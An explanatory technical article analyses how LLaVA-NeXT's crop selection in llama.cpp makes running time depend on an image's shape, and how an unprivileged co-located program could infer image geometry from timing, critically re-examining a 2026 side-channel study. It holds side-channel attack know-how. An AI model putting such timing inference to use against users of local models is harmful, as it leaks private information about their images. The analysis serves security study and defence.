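# How the running time of a local vision-language model reveals an image's shape to other programs

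## How a local model processes an image, and what other programs can observe

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph, a scanned contract or an X-ray and ask what the image shows. Many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop or workstation, and people with sensitive images often prefer to run them there because the images never leave the machine.

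Running a model locally does not hide everything about an image. Many of these models do more work, and so take longer, for images of some sizes and shapes than for others. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026), two computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University, argued from measurements on desktop computers that another program on the same machine can work out an image's proportions from that time, without special permissions or access to the image. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, which is a way of learning about data from the effects of processing it, such as the time taken.

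### From image file to reply

Suppose a user gives a square image, 672 pixels on each side, to LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model. The user runs the model with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers.

The image file on disk holds compressed data. As the source file *mtmd-helper.cpp* shows, llama.cpp begins by decoding it into raw pixels of three bytes each, about 1.35 million bytes for this image. Preprocessing comes next. The older LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to a single square of 336×336 pixels. LLaVA-NeXT cuts the image into a number of fixed-size crops that depends on its size and shape, and adds one reduced view of the whole. The example image yields four crops and the reduced view, five pieces of 336×336 pixels in all. (Hadad and Guri call each piece a "patch", a word that usually means something much smaller.)

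The pieces then go to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The encoder divides each 336×336-pixel piece into patches of 14×14 pixels, which gives 24×24, or 576, patches, and produces a vector for each. According to the source file *mtmd.cpp*, llama.cpp encodes the pieces of a LLaVA image one after another, not as a single batch, so every extra piece adds encoding time.

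A small network called the projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, the form that the language model takes as input. Each token represents part of the image, and the language model processes it much as it does a piece of text. In LLaVA models, every patch becomes one token, so the example image produces 5×576, or 2,880, tokens. Other models combine patches at this step. Qwen2-VL, for instance, merges each 2×2 block of patches into one token.

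The language model then processes its whole input, the visual tokens and the user's question, before it writes anything. This stage is prompt evaluation, which researchers often call "prefill". (The log messages in llama.cpp label the image's part of this stage "decoding", a word most authors reserve for writing the reply.) The program feeds in the visual tokens in batches, each up to a set number of tokens. With a limit of 512, the 2,880 tokens in the example need six passes through the language model, while the 576 tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image need two.

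The reply begins only after that. The model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each token back in as input for the next, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

### Which stages grow with the number of visual tokens

*Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to speed these models up, gives the total running time as encoding time, plus prompt-evaluation time, plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. The image affects each term differently.

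| Stage | What its duration depends on |
|---|---|
| Decoding the file | Pixels in the original image |
| Resizing and cropping | Pixels in the original image and number of crops |
| Vision encoder and projector | Number of patches, and so number of crops |
| Prompt evaluation | Visual tokens plus text tokens |
| Each output token | Mostly the size of the language model; slightly the visual tokens |
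| The whole reply | Mostly its length |

The work of evaluating a prompt can grow faster than the token count. One part of it, attention, compares tokens in pairs, so five times as many tokens means about 25 times as many comparisons. The rest grows in proportion to the token count. Visual tokens account for most of the work because they usually far outnumber the words of the question. Zhang and colleagues give a typical range of 576 to more than 4,000 visual tokens per request.

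Visual tokens also add slightly to the data the computer reads during the reply stage. For each output token, it reads all of the model's weights and a stored record of the input. By the same survey's figures, 20 images fill about 13 gigabytes of this record in a large model with 72 billion parameters, or about 0.65 gigabytes per image. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 144 gigabytes, so one image adds less than half a percent to what the computer reads at each step.

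Measurements of the wait before the first word are consistent with more visual tokens causing a longer wait, though they rarely isolate the effect of token count. In tests of models for diagnosing crop diseases, *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses 576 visual tokens, took 464 milliseconds to produce its first token, while Qwen3-VL-2B, which uses 128 to 256, took about 130 milliseconds. Part of this gap comes from LLaVA's much larger language model. *FastVLM* (2024), which divides the same wait into encoder time and prompt evaluation, found that the vision encoder takes up most of the wait when a model with a small language model processes a high-resolution image.

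An observer who sees only when the model starts and stops has a further difficulty, because the reply takes time as well. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, timed five small models on a laptop graphics card and found that a simple linear formula described the results well. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it reads:

running time ≈ 0.67 ms × input tokens + 8.18 ms × output tokens + 143 ms

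This model converts a 224×224-pixel image into 73 visual tokens and an 896×896-pixel image into 1,033. By the formula, processing the extra 960 tokens takes about 640 milliseconds, the same time as generating 79 more tokens of reply. Reply length varies by far more than that. When Zhan and colleagues held the image size fixed and changed only the number of objects in the picture, average reply length ranged from 95 to 482 tokens. On such a machine, an observer could easily mistake a crowded picture for a large one.

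The share of time each stage takes depends on the request and the hardware. When the same researchers asked for a one-word answer, the replies were about three tokens long, which removed nearly all of this variation. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which timed models on phones with a request for a one-sentence description, concluded that processing the image and prompt mainly determines the wait. Hadad and Guri put prompt evaluation, in which they include image encoding, at more than 95% of the run on their desktop machine. The laptop results probably differ because encoding and prompt evaluation require a lot of arithmetic, which a graphics card does quickly and a general-purpose processor does slowly, while writing the reply depends more on how fast the computer can read its memory.

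### Running time as a side channel

Suppose a program processes a secret key one binary digit at a time, performing a one-millisecond multiplication only when the digit is 1. The rest of its work always takes ten milliseconds. If the program finishes in 14 milliseconds, the key contains four 1s. Anyone who can time the program accurately enough can learn this without access to the key.

That is a timing side channel. The study of such attacks on cryptography goes back to 1996, when *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, by the American cryptographer Paul Kocher, showed that timing can reveal far more than a count of 1s. The attacker collects timings for many known messages and guesses the key digit by digit. For each guess, the attacker calculates how long that step should have taken for each message and subtracts the result from the measured total.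 A correct guess reduces the scatter among the timings, while a wrong guess increases it. The attacker then reuses the same timings for the next digit, until the whole key is known. In a test using 250 timings at a time, the correct guess left less scatter than the wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons.

The image case needs much less ingenuity. As in the example above, the program does a different amount of work for different secrets. Here the secret is the image's geometry (its width, height, aspect ratio and total pixel count), and the extra work is an entire crop or several hundred tokens. Kocher's multiplications took about 1.2 milliseconds each and varied by about 1%, whereas Hadad and Guri report gaps of tens of seconds between image shapes, so a single run may be enough. The timing also reveals less, because all images that lead to the same number of crops take about the same time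 and the observer cannot tell them apart.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, points out that when a system's work varies with its input, the variation can let an attacker delay the system and let an observer learn from it. For example, an object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects and then discards duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. An attacker can alter an image so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes, slowing it down, and an observer who times this step learns something about the detector's internal state. Another example is speculative decoding, which speeds up a system by drafting several words ahead and keeping however many turn out to be acceptable. The number kept depends on the query, and observers of network traffic have used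 this to identify queries with more than 90% accuracy.

When the number of crops varies with the image, an attacker who can choose the image can slow the model down, and an observer who cannot choose it may still learn something about it from the running time. Capping the number of crops limits the delay an attacker can cause but does not stop the leak, because the running time still varies with the image below the cap. Gu and colleagues treat timing leaks as a related problem rather than a kind of slowdown attack, because the observer does not have to make the system do extra work.

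### What isolation prevents, and who is watching

Modern operating systems give each running program, or process, its own address space and block attempts to read another process's memory. A program running alongside the model therefore cannot simply copy the pixels, the question or the reply from the model's memory.

Even when processes are isolated, the model shares processor cores, the bandwidth to main memory, and caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) with other processes. A heavy job in one process therefore has effects that others can detect. The operating system also publishes workload figures. On Linux, the file /proc/stat lists how long each core has spent busy and idle. Kocher noted in 1996 that some operating systems reveal how much processor time each process uses.

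The relevant observer is a co-located program, meaning that it runs on the same computer as the model, perhaps hidden inside an application that the user installed for another purpose. It is unprivileged, meaning that it runs without administrator rights, and passive, meaning that it sends the model no images or questions and does not interfere with the run.

Hadad and Guri assume an observer of this kind that runs under the same user account as the model but cannot read the input image or capture the screen. Memory isolation alone does not guarantee this, because on many desktop systems a program can open any file that belongs to the user who started it. Such a program could read the image directly and would not need a side channel. The assumption is more realistic on phones and under some desktop packaging systems, which confine each application to its own files.

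Such an observer might want to learn the image's geometry, its content or the text of the conversation. Running time gives the most direct evidence of geometry. It reveals little about content, meaning what the image depicts. In Hadad and Guri's tests, images of equal size but different kinds differed by less than 3% in running time. Content can still affect the total running time by changing the length of the reply, as the 95-to-482-token range above suggests, but the observer then has to separate that effect from that of geometry.

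Earlier work on local models focused on recovering text. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an unprivileged program that used the processor cache to detect which rows of the vocabulary table the model had just looked up, and so which words it was handling. They used the timing of the output steps to work out the order of the words in the reply. The recovered replies had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the true text, meaning that about one-twentieth of the text needed correction. The average for users' inputs was 17.3%.

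That method does not work on the image itself. A word enters the language model as a number, which the model looks up in the vocabulary table. In llama.cpp, a visual token arrives from the projector as a finished vector, so there is no lookup for the cache to expose. The model does look up the words of its reply, so if a user asks for a description of a private picture, another program could learn the picture's content from those lookups.

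## LLaVA-NeXT: how an image's size and shape set the number of crops

The vision encoder in LLaVA-NeXT accepts only squares of 336×336 pixels. If a program shrinks a whole page to that size, small print becomes unreadable. The research group LLaVA (2024) therefore introduced AnyRes with the model. This method spreads a larger version of the image over several squares. The program picks one canvas from a short list, in which every canvas is made up of whole squares. It scales the image to fit inside the canvas, fills the leftover space with plain padding and cuts the canvas into crops. The encoder also receives an overview, which is the whole image shrunk to fit one square.

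The extra squares help most with reading. In a later LLaVA post, a small model of this kind was tested on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, and scored 58.8 with up to four squares and the overview, but 37.3 with a single view. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the scores were 51.1 and 51.2, so the extra squares made almost no difference.

The encoder does the same work for the overview as for any other square, so the crop counts below include it.

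LLaVA's announcement lists seven grids: 2×2, and strips of two, three or four squares in either direction. The model's released configuration omits the strips of four. The remaining five grids give canvases of 336×672, 672×336, 672×672, 1008×336 and 336×1008 pixels (width × height). *llava next*, the model's documentation in the open-source library MindNLP, lists the same five as the default.

### How llama.cpp chooses a canvas

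The function that picks the canvas is in llama.cpp's *mtmd-image.cpp*. For an image of width w and height h, it takes each canvas of width W and height H in turn and does the following:

1. It finds the largest scale at which the image fits the canvas with its proportions unchanged: s = min(W/w, H/h).
2. It multiplies the scaled width by the scaled height, after dropping any fraction of a pixel from each. This gives the scaled area.
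3. If the scaled area is larger than the original area, w×h, it uses the original area instead, since enlarging an image adds no detail. The result is the usable area.
4. It subtracts the usable area from the area of the canvas, which gives the wasted area.

The program then takes the canvas with the largest usable area. If several canvases tie, it takes the one with the least wasted area, and if they still tie, the one that comes first in the list.

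A phone screenshot might measure 1080×2340 pixels. On the 672×672 canvas, its height limits the scale to 672/2340, or about 0.287, so it shrinks to 310×672 pixels, an area of 208,320. The 336×672 canvas gives the same area because it is just as tall and still wide enough. On the 336×1008 canvas, the width limits the scale to 336/1080, or about 0.311, so the screenshot shrinks to 336×728 pixels, an area of 244,608. The two sideways canvases give only 52,080 each. The program therefore chooses 336×1008, which produces three squares and the overview, or four crops.

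The table gives the usable area, in pixels, of six images on the three relevant canvases. The last column gives the number of crops under the rule as stated above.

| Image | On 672×672 | On 336×672 | On 336×1008 | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 672×672 | 451,584 | 112,896 | 112,896 | 5 |
| Large 1:2 image, 1000×2000 | 225,792 | 225,792 | 225,792 | 3 |
| A4 page at 300 dots per inch, 2480×3508 | 319,200 | 159,600 | 159,600 | 5 |
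| 3:4 phone photo, 3024×4032 | 338,688 | 150,528 | 150,528 | 5 |
| Phone screenshot, 1080×2340 | 208,320 | 208,320 | 244,608 | 4 |
| Thumbnail, 300×300 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 3 |

The tie-break decides the canvas for two of these images. The 1:2 image shrinks to 336×672 pixels on all three canvases. It fills the 336×672 canvas and leaves part of the other two empty, so the program chooses 336×672, the smallest. The thumbnail is smaller than every canvas, so its usable area is always its original 90,000 pixels. The smallest canvas again wastes the least space, so the program spreads the thumbnail over two squares even though it would fit in one.

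### Where the count changes

The same arithmetic gives a general pattern. Let r be the long side of a large image divided by its short side, and measure area in units of one 336×336 square. For canvases turned the same way as the image, the usable areas are:

- 672×672: 4/r
- 336×672: r up to a ratio of 2, and 4/r beyond it
- 336×1008: r up to a ratio of 3, and 9/r beyond it

4/r is larger than r when r is below 2, so LLaVA-NeXT uses the 2×2 canvas. When r is exactly 2, all three canvases have a usable area of 2, and the tie-break selects the strip of two. When r is above 2, LLaVA-NeXT uses the strip of three.

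Large images therefore produce five crops if the long side is less than twice the short side, three if it is exactly twice, and four if it is more than twice. For example, a 1000×1999 image produces five crops, a 1000×2000 image three, and a 1000×2001 image four.

Few everyday images have a ratio of exactly 2. Most 360-degree photos do, and so do screenshots from phones with 1080×2160 screens. Ordinary photos, office documents and video frames are squarer, while screenshots from most recent phones are narrower.

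Small images follow a different pattern because of the cap in step 3. Any image that fits inside 336×672 pixels, upright or sideways, keeps all its pixels on the smallest canvas and gives three crops, whatever its shape. A 300×500 picture, a 200×600 banner and the square thumbnail all fit. A 336×336 square also gives three crops, but a 337×337 square gives five, because it would have to shrink to fit a strip and so goes to the 2×2 canvas.

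In June 2025, *mtmd : refactor llava-uhd preprocessing logic* (ngxson, 2025) rewrote this part of llama.cpp to fix a crash when Meta's Llama 4 models processed images of certain proportions. If neither side of an image is longer than one square, the new code skips the canvases and uses only the overview, so a 300×300 thumbnail now gives one crop instead of three. Debian's *clip.cpp*, from the version of llama.cpp that the Linux distribution packaged in January 2026, includes this change, and so does the May 2026 code. The rule for choosing among canvases is unchanged.

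The full pattern for LLaVA-NeXT in llama.cpp is therefore:

| Short side (pixels) | Long side | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Over 336 | Less than twice the short side | 5 |
| Over 336 | Exactly twice the short side | 3 |
| Over 336 | More than twice the short side | 4 |
| 336 or less | Over 672 pixels | 4 |
| 336 or less | 337 to 672 pixels | 3 |
| 336 or less | 336 pixels or less | 1 (3 before June 2025) |

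### Usable pixels or matching proportions?

Hadad and Guri's formula for the total number of crops, m×n+1 for a grid of m by n squares, agrees with the code. However, they write that the model selects the grid that "minimizes aspect ratio distortion", which is not how the code selects it.

For LLaVA-NeXT, llama.cpp does not distort the image on any canvas. It keeps the proportions and pads the rest, so distortion is zero everywhere and cannot decide the matter. A more charitable reading is that the program picks the canvas whose proportions are closest to the image's. That rule often gives the same answer, but it fails for some of the most common images on a phone:

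| Image | Long side ÷ short side | Crops if proportions decided | Crops in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 3:4 photo | 1.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 9:16 video frame, 1080×1920 | 1.78 | 3 | 5 |
| 1:2 image | 2.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Screenshot, 1080×2340 | 2.17 | 3 | 4 |

The video frame is closer in shape to a strip of two crops than to a square, but it would shrink to 336×597 pixels on the strip, compared with 378×672 on the 2×2 canvas. The program uses the 2×2 canvas, despite the large amount of padding, because it preserves about a quarter more pixels.

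With these five canvases, a phone's photos and video frames give five crops and its tall screenshots give four. Hadad and Guri write that a vertical smartphone image commonly triggers a 1×2 grid, which gives three crops, but an observer who took three crops as the sign of a phone image would usually be wrong with these canvases.

Their experiment cannot show which description is right, because it compares squares with 1:2 images, and both rules give the same counts for those shapes. Those counts are also the highest and lowest possible for a large image, so the time difference should be the largest this model produces. The paper gives its llama.cpp version only as "b3456...", but the 2025 change does not affect large images, so the expected counts are five for squares and three for 1:2 images whether or not that version includes the change.

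### From crops to visual tokens

Each crop yields 576 visual tokens. LLaVA's later post gives the total for a grid of a by b squares with T tokens each as (a×b+1)×T. For LLaVA-NeXT, the possible totals are:

- three crops: 1,728 visual tokens
- four crops: 2,304 visual tokens
- five crops: 2,880 visual tokens

llama.cpp's guide to these models, *LLaVA*, gives 2,880 tokens as its example for an image in LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) and recommends leaving room for at least 3,000 tokens of input. It also suggests using the token count to tell which model is running, since an image produces 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and more in LLaVA-1.6. Since the 2025 change, that test fails for the smallest images, which produce 576 tokens in both.

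These totals are specific to llama.cpp. The model's original implementation includes a further step, "unpadding", which removes most of the tokens that cover only padding. For an upright 3:4 photo, the four squares of the 2×2 canvas, at 24×24 tokens each, form a map of 48×48 tokens. The photo fills the full height of the canvas but only three-quarters of its width, so the program keeps 36 of the 48 columns. It then adds one marker token to the end of each of the 48 rows, which makes 48×37, or 1,776 tokens. With the overview's 576, the total is 2,352.

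The same calculation for other images gives a much finer scale:

| Image | Crops | Tokens in llama.cpp | Tokens after unpadding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 672×672 | 5 | 2,880 | 2,928 |
| 3:4 photo, upright | 5 | 2,880 | 2,352 |
| 3:4 photo, sideways | 5 | 2,880 | 2,340 |
| A4 page, upright | 5 | 2,880 | 2,256 |
| Screenshot, 1080×2340 | 4 | 2,304 | 1,876 |
| 1:2 image, upright | 3 | 1,728 | 1,776 |

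After unpadding, an A4 page has 23% fewer tokens than a square image. Turning a photo on its side also changes the token count slightly, because a wide image has fewer rows and so fewer row markers.

*llava : support v1.6*, the change that first added the model to llama.cpp, describes its support for unpadding as preliminary. The developers left out the step that removes tokens because it appeared to make no difference to answer quality. The version of llama.cpp that Debian packaged in February 2026 still adds up the tokens from every crop.

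Skipping the unpadding step makes the program slower for most images, but it also hides detail about their shape from an observer. In software that does unpad, prompt evaluation time would vary with the image's exact proportions, and an observer who measured it precisely enough might tell an A4 page from a square. Encoding time would not reveal this difference, since the encoder processes all five crops in full before the program discards any tokens.

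### How much the count reveals

If an observer learns from the running time that llama.cpp processed exactly five crops, then the image's short side is over 336 pixels and its long side is less than twice the length of the short side. That is true of a square photo, a 3:4 photo, a widescreen video frame, an A4 page, and scans of US Letter and US Legal paper, whose ratios are about 1.29 and 1.65.

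The count does not reveal orientation either. Every strip on the list appears both upright and sideways, so turning an image by 90 degrees changes the canvas but not the number of crops. A count of four could come from a tall screenshot, a long receipt or a wide panorama.

Scans of documents on ordinary paper all give five crops, which weakens one of the risks that Hadad and Guri describe. They suggest that timing alone could show whether an employee is reviewing standard legal documents or specialised technical ones. In their combined timing and cache experiment, the simulated medical reports are 1:2 images, a shape that no standard office paper has. A real report on A4 paper would give the same number of crops as the square images in that experiment.

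Information theory offers a way to put a limit on the leak. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an observation has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information it provides is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With three outcomes, this is largest when all three are equally likely, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The 2025 change added a fourth outcome, a single crop, which raises the limit to 2 bits. By comparison, identifying an image's exact width and height takes about 24 bits if each side can be anything up to 4,000 pixels and every size is equally likely.

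Real images are unlikely to be so evenly spread. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of a user's images give five crops, 5% give four and 5% give three. The average falls to:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits

Most of that information comes from the rare cases. Seeing five crops provides only 0.15 bits, because the observer already expected five. Seeing three or four provides 4.3 bits. For this user, the timing would usually reveal almost nothing, but occasionally it would reveal that an image was unusual.

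The crop count's usefulness depends on what else the observer knows. An observer who knows that a user works only with A4 scans and tall phone screenshots can use the count to tell them apart every time, but the count doesn't help distinguish contracts from square diagrams.

The limit applies to the crop count, but total running time could reveal slightly more. A 12-megapixel photo takes longer to decode and resize than a small square image, even though both give five crops. The difference is normally a fraction of a second, so an observer could notice it in a much longer run only if the machine were doing little else.

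### Do other models use the same rule?

Llama 4 used LLaVA-NeXT's five canvases in llama.cpp until 2025, when *mtmd : refactor llava-uhd preprocessing logic* replaced them with every grid up to 3×3 except 1×1 and kept the selection rule. An image can now produce 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 crops. A large A4 page gives ten, and the 1080×2340 screenshot gives seven. Size also affects the count more than before, since a 672×672 square gives five crops and a much larger square gives ten.

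A software update can change how a model processes images, as happened with InternVL, another open family of vision-language models. Debian's January 2026 version of llama.cpp resized every InternVL image to one fixed square, so the amount of work did not depend on the image. By May 2026, llama.cpp was dividing InternVL images into crops, using the same selection rule as LLaVA-NeXT with a separate list of canvases.

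Other models in the May 2026 code use different rules:

| Model | How llama.cpp sets the grid |
|---|---|
| LFM2 | Leaves smaller images whole; for larger ones, picks the grid with the closest ratio of width to height |
| MiniCPM-V | Sets an approximate number of crops from the pixel count, up to nine, then picks the grid with the closest proportions on a logarithmic scale |
| Idefics3 | Scales the long side to a fixed length, then rounds the short side up to whole crops |

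LFM2's rule is close to the one that Hadad and Guri attribute to LLaVA-NeXT. The rules of MiniCPM-V and Idefics3 can give different crop counts for shapes that get the same count in LLaVA-NeXT. In MiniCPM-V, a large square image gets a 3×3 grid and an overview, ten crops in all. A large A4 scan gets a 2×4 grid and an overview, nine crops in all, because its proportions fall just on the 1:2 side of the midpoint between 1:1 and 1:2 on a logarithmic scale. With Idefics3's rule, if the long side spans four crops, a square gives 17 crops and an A4 page gives 13.

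Some models do not use crops. Qwen2-VL, for example, processes each image whole at close to its original size, and its token count grows with the number of pixels.

LLaVA's researchers later extended AnyRes to grids of up to 6×6 and limited the number of visual tokens. If an image's total exceeds the limit, the program reduces the number of tokens from each crop until the total fits. An image on a 6×6 grid has 37 crops, which at 729 tokens each would make 26,973 tokens. With a limit of 7,290, each crop keeps about 197.

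The token limit makes prompt evaluation take about the same time for all images that reach it, but the encoder still processes every crop. In LLaVA's tests with a limit of 3,645 tokens, a set of benchmarks took about 20 minutes to run with grids of up to 2×2, 24 minutes with up to 4×4, and 30 minutes with up to 6×6. Those tests used a language model with half a billion parameters. With a larger model, prompt evaluation would take up more of the total time, so the extra encoding would be less noticeable.

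## The 2026 experiment that timed square and tall images

Since LLaVA-NeXT in llama.cpp processes five crops for a large square image and three for a large 1:2 image, the square should take longer. In March 2026, Hadad and Guri published timings from two desktop computers, and the square took longer on both. The difference was close to what would be expected from the crop counts on one computer but much larger on the other, and Hadad and Guri do not explain why.

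### How they ran the tests

The main computer had an Intel Core i7-13700 processor, and the second, used to check the results, had an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. Both processors have 16 cores, and both computers ran Ubuntu Linux. The model's weights were compressed to between four and five bits each instead of 16. At that size, a language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes.

Hadad and Guri generated all the images with a program, 250 for each category. One set varied only in shape, with squares and 1:2 images. Another varied in content, with imitation documents, X-rays and landscapes, along with random noise. Generated images make it easy to change one property at a time, but these images include no shape that produces four crops.

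Linux normally moves running programs between processor cores, which makes timings vary. To prevent this, the researchers pinned the model to core 4. They ran the measuring program on core 5 or, in some tests, on the same core as the model. This setup favours the observer, because a real observer can choose its own core but cannot pin somebody else's program.

They also tested "cold" and "warm" caches. For the cold runs, they emptied Linux's cache of recently read files before each image, which requires administrator rights. The computer then had to read the model from disk again. For the warm runs, they used the model repeatedly without emptying the cache, as someone asking about several images in a row would.

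The paper does not report the size of the language model, the number of threads (parallel strands of work) it used, the question that went with each image, or the length of the replies, all of which affect how to read the results.

### Squares took longer every time

On the Intel computer, square images took about 110 seconds on average and 1:2 images about 48 seconds. A single cut-off time separated every square image from every 1:2 image. Warm runs were slightly faster than cold ones, but the gap stayed the same. Turning the 1:2 images on their side made no difference, as the grid rule predicts.

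On the AMD computer, squares took 29 seconds and 1:2 images 18 seconds.

These effects are large. If an observer correctly identifies all 250 images of one shape, the true error rate for that shape is probably below about 1.2%, by the statistical "rule of three" (three divided by the number of trials). That estimate applies only to the same two shapes on the same computer under the same conditions.

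### Does the time follow the number of crops?

If every crop took the same time and nothing else took any, squares would take 5/3, or 1.67, times as long as 1:2 images. Some work does not depend on the crops, such as processing the words of the question, so a slightly better model is:

running time = fixed time + number of crops × time per crop

With two measurements, this equation has one solution for each computer. The table uses the rounded times from the paper's comparison of the two processors. The Intel times in that comparison are one second longer than the averages above.

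| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2 image, 3 crops | 49 s | 18 s |
| Square image, 5 crops | 111 s | 29 s |
| Ratio | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| Average time per crop, 1:2 | 16.3 s | 6.0 s |
| Average time per crop, square | 22.2 s | 5.8 s |
| Time for each additional crop | 31 s | 5.5 s |
| Fixed time | −44 s | 1.5 s |

The AMD times fit a fixed time of 1.5 seconds plus 5.5 seconds per crop, which gives 18 seconds for three crops and 29 for five. Because the published times are in whole seconds, the fixed time could be anything from zero to about 3.5 seconds. These values are plausible, but they are weak evidence that time rises evenly with each crop, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

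The Intel times do not fit a constant time per crop. Tall images, with three crops, took 49 seconds, and squares, with five, took 62 seconds longer. A straight line through these two points implies that a run with no crops would take minus 44 seconds, and rounding changes that by only about two seconds. If the time had grown in proportion to the number of crops, squares would have taken about 82 seconds, 29 fewer than they did. Hadad and Guri attribute the whole gap to the number of crops and do not explain the extra 29 seconds.

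The work done by attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, but this effect is too small to explain the ratio of 2.27. For a model with seven billion parameters and 2,880 visual tokens, attention accounts for roughly 5 to 10% of the arithmetic, which would raise the expected ratio from 1.67 to between 1.70 and 1.74. To reach 2.27, attention would have to take up about two-thirds of the time for a square image. The AMD computer also did this extra work, yet its ratio was below 1.67.

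Cache size is another possible explanation, but a weak one. The last-level cache, the largest on the processor, holds 30 megabytes on the Intel chip and 64 on the AMD chip. The data for five crops, but not for three, may have overflowed the smaller cache. But the AMD chip's 64 megabytes are split into two caches of 32, each serving eight cores. A program pinned to one core can fill only one of them, so the two computers should have behaved much alike.

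The Intel processor may also have slowed down during longer runs. Intel rates the i7-13700 at 65 watts for sustained work but lets it use up to 219 watts for short periods, after which it may have to reduce its speed. This would explain the measured times only if the processor ran at about half speed after the first 49 seconds. Several busy cores could use enough power to cause that, but a single core normally would not.

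More than one core may have been busy. On the AMD computer, the model processed 2,880 visual tokens in 29 seconds, or about 99 per second. The language models that llama.cpp's guide lists for this version of LLaVA have at least seven billion parameters, and each token needs about two operations per parameter. That is roughly 1.4 trillion operations per second, about twice the theoretical maximum for one core of that processor, even with 8-bit numbers. Either more than one core ran the model, a graphics card helped, or the model or token count was smaller than the paper's description suggests.

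Hadad and Guri name power settings as something future studies should vary. Recording the processor's speed during each run would probably settle the question.

Timing an image with four crops, such as a tall phone screenshot, would also help. On the AMD computer, the straight line predicts 23.5 seconds. On the Intel computer, the midpoint between the two measured times is 80 seconds, which is also the cut-off the researchers' classifier used to separate tall images from squares, so a screenshot could be classified as either.

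That cut-off would be useless on the AMD computer, where both shapes finish in under 30 seconds. An observer has to know what times to expect on a particular machine, either from test runs on similar hardware or from timing many of the user's images and noticing that the times form groups. Calculating the expected times from the crop counts would have worked reasonably well on the AMD computer but badly on the Intel one.

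### What the log measured

The published times came from llama.cpp's own log, which records a "prompt eval time" after each run, not from a separate program monitoring the model. Hadad and Guri describe this figure as the time spent encoding the image and projecting the result into the language model, but the source code does not support that description.

A change to llama.cpp's timing code, *llama : llama_perf + option to disable timings during decode*, shows how the program adds up the figure. A clock starts when the language model receives its first input and stops when the program waits for the result. The program counts that time as prompt evaluation if the language model processed several tokens, or as part of writing the reply if it processed only one.

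llama.cpp logs the vision encoder's time on a separate line. Whether the prompt clock also covers the encoder depends on the order of the work:

- In older versions, the program encodes the whole image before it gives the language model anything. The clock has not started yet, so the figure leaves out the encoder.
- In the newer version that Debian packaged, llama.cpp first gives the language model any text that comes before the image, then encodes the image, and then passes on the visual tokens. The clock is probably already running during encoding, so the figure includes the encoder.

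The version number in the paper, "b3456...", leaves it unclear which case applies. It may be a llama.cpp build number or the start of a commit identifier, the long code that labels each change to the software. Build 3456 dates from mid-2024, which would mean the older order, but the researchers report using one version for all their experiments, including tests of Qwen2-VL, which came out after that build. If the characters are from a commit identifier, they do not reveal a date.

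In both cases, the figure includes the time the language model spends processing the visual tokens. This probably accounts for most of the delay, although Hadad and Guri present their work as an attack on the vision encoder. LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, while the smallest language model in llama.cpp's guide has seven billion. The two networks process about the same number of vectors, so the encoder does only about 4% of the arithmetic.

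Whether the log included the encoder matters more for explaining the leak than for exploiting it. An observer sees the computer working during both stages, and both take longer with more crops. If the log left out the encoder, the full timing gap between the shapes would be slightly larger than the published one.

### From the log to an outside observer

An unprivileged program cannot normally see the model's internal timings, but Hadad and Guri argue that it does not need them. Prompt evaluation took up more than 95% of each run, so the total time, which the program could estimate from processor activity, would be almost the same as the logged prompt evaluation time.

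That inference is reasonable for their runs, but it depends on the replies being very short. If prompt evaluation took 48 seconds and accounted for at least 95% of the run, everything else, including loading the model and writing the reply, took at most 2.5 seconds. With ordinary desktop memory, reading about 4 gigabytes of weights for each output token takes at least about 0.05 seconds. The replies to the 1:2 images therefore had at most about 50 tokens, and probably far fewer.

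Many people ask for more than that. The older llama.cpp program for LLaVA requested a detailed description by default and allowed up to 256 tokens. At 0.07 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take 14 seconds. On the Intel computer, the times for squares and 1:2 images would still be well separated. On the AMD computer, 14 seconds is longer than the 11-second gap between them, so a tall image with a long reply could take longer than a square with a short one. The observer would then need to tell when prompt evaluation ended and the reply began.

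The paper's timings show that the signal exists inside the model's process. The paper does not include a test in which a separate program read /proc/stat, worked out when a run started and ended, and guessed the image's shape, so it gives no error rate for guesses made from outside the process.

### Same shape, different content

Hadad and Guri compared the four kinds of content using only 672×672 images to find out whether timing reveals anything besides shape. They also counted last-level cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from main memory because it is not in the largest cache. The last column of this table divides their miss counts by their times.

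| Content | Average time | Cache misses | Misses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 107.4 s | 16.9 billion | 157 million |
| Document | 107.6 s | 17.6 billion | 164 million |
| Landscape | 109.0 s | 17.8 billion | 163 million |
| X-ray | 110.5 s | 17.9 billion | 162 million |

The averages span only about three seconds. Documents and noise look nothing alike, but their averages differ by 0.2 seconds. The researchers concluded that normal variation between runs would hide these differences, and times for different content overlap in their plot of individual runs. These results suggest that timing reveals the grid but very little about what the picture shows.

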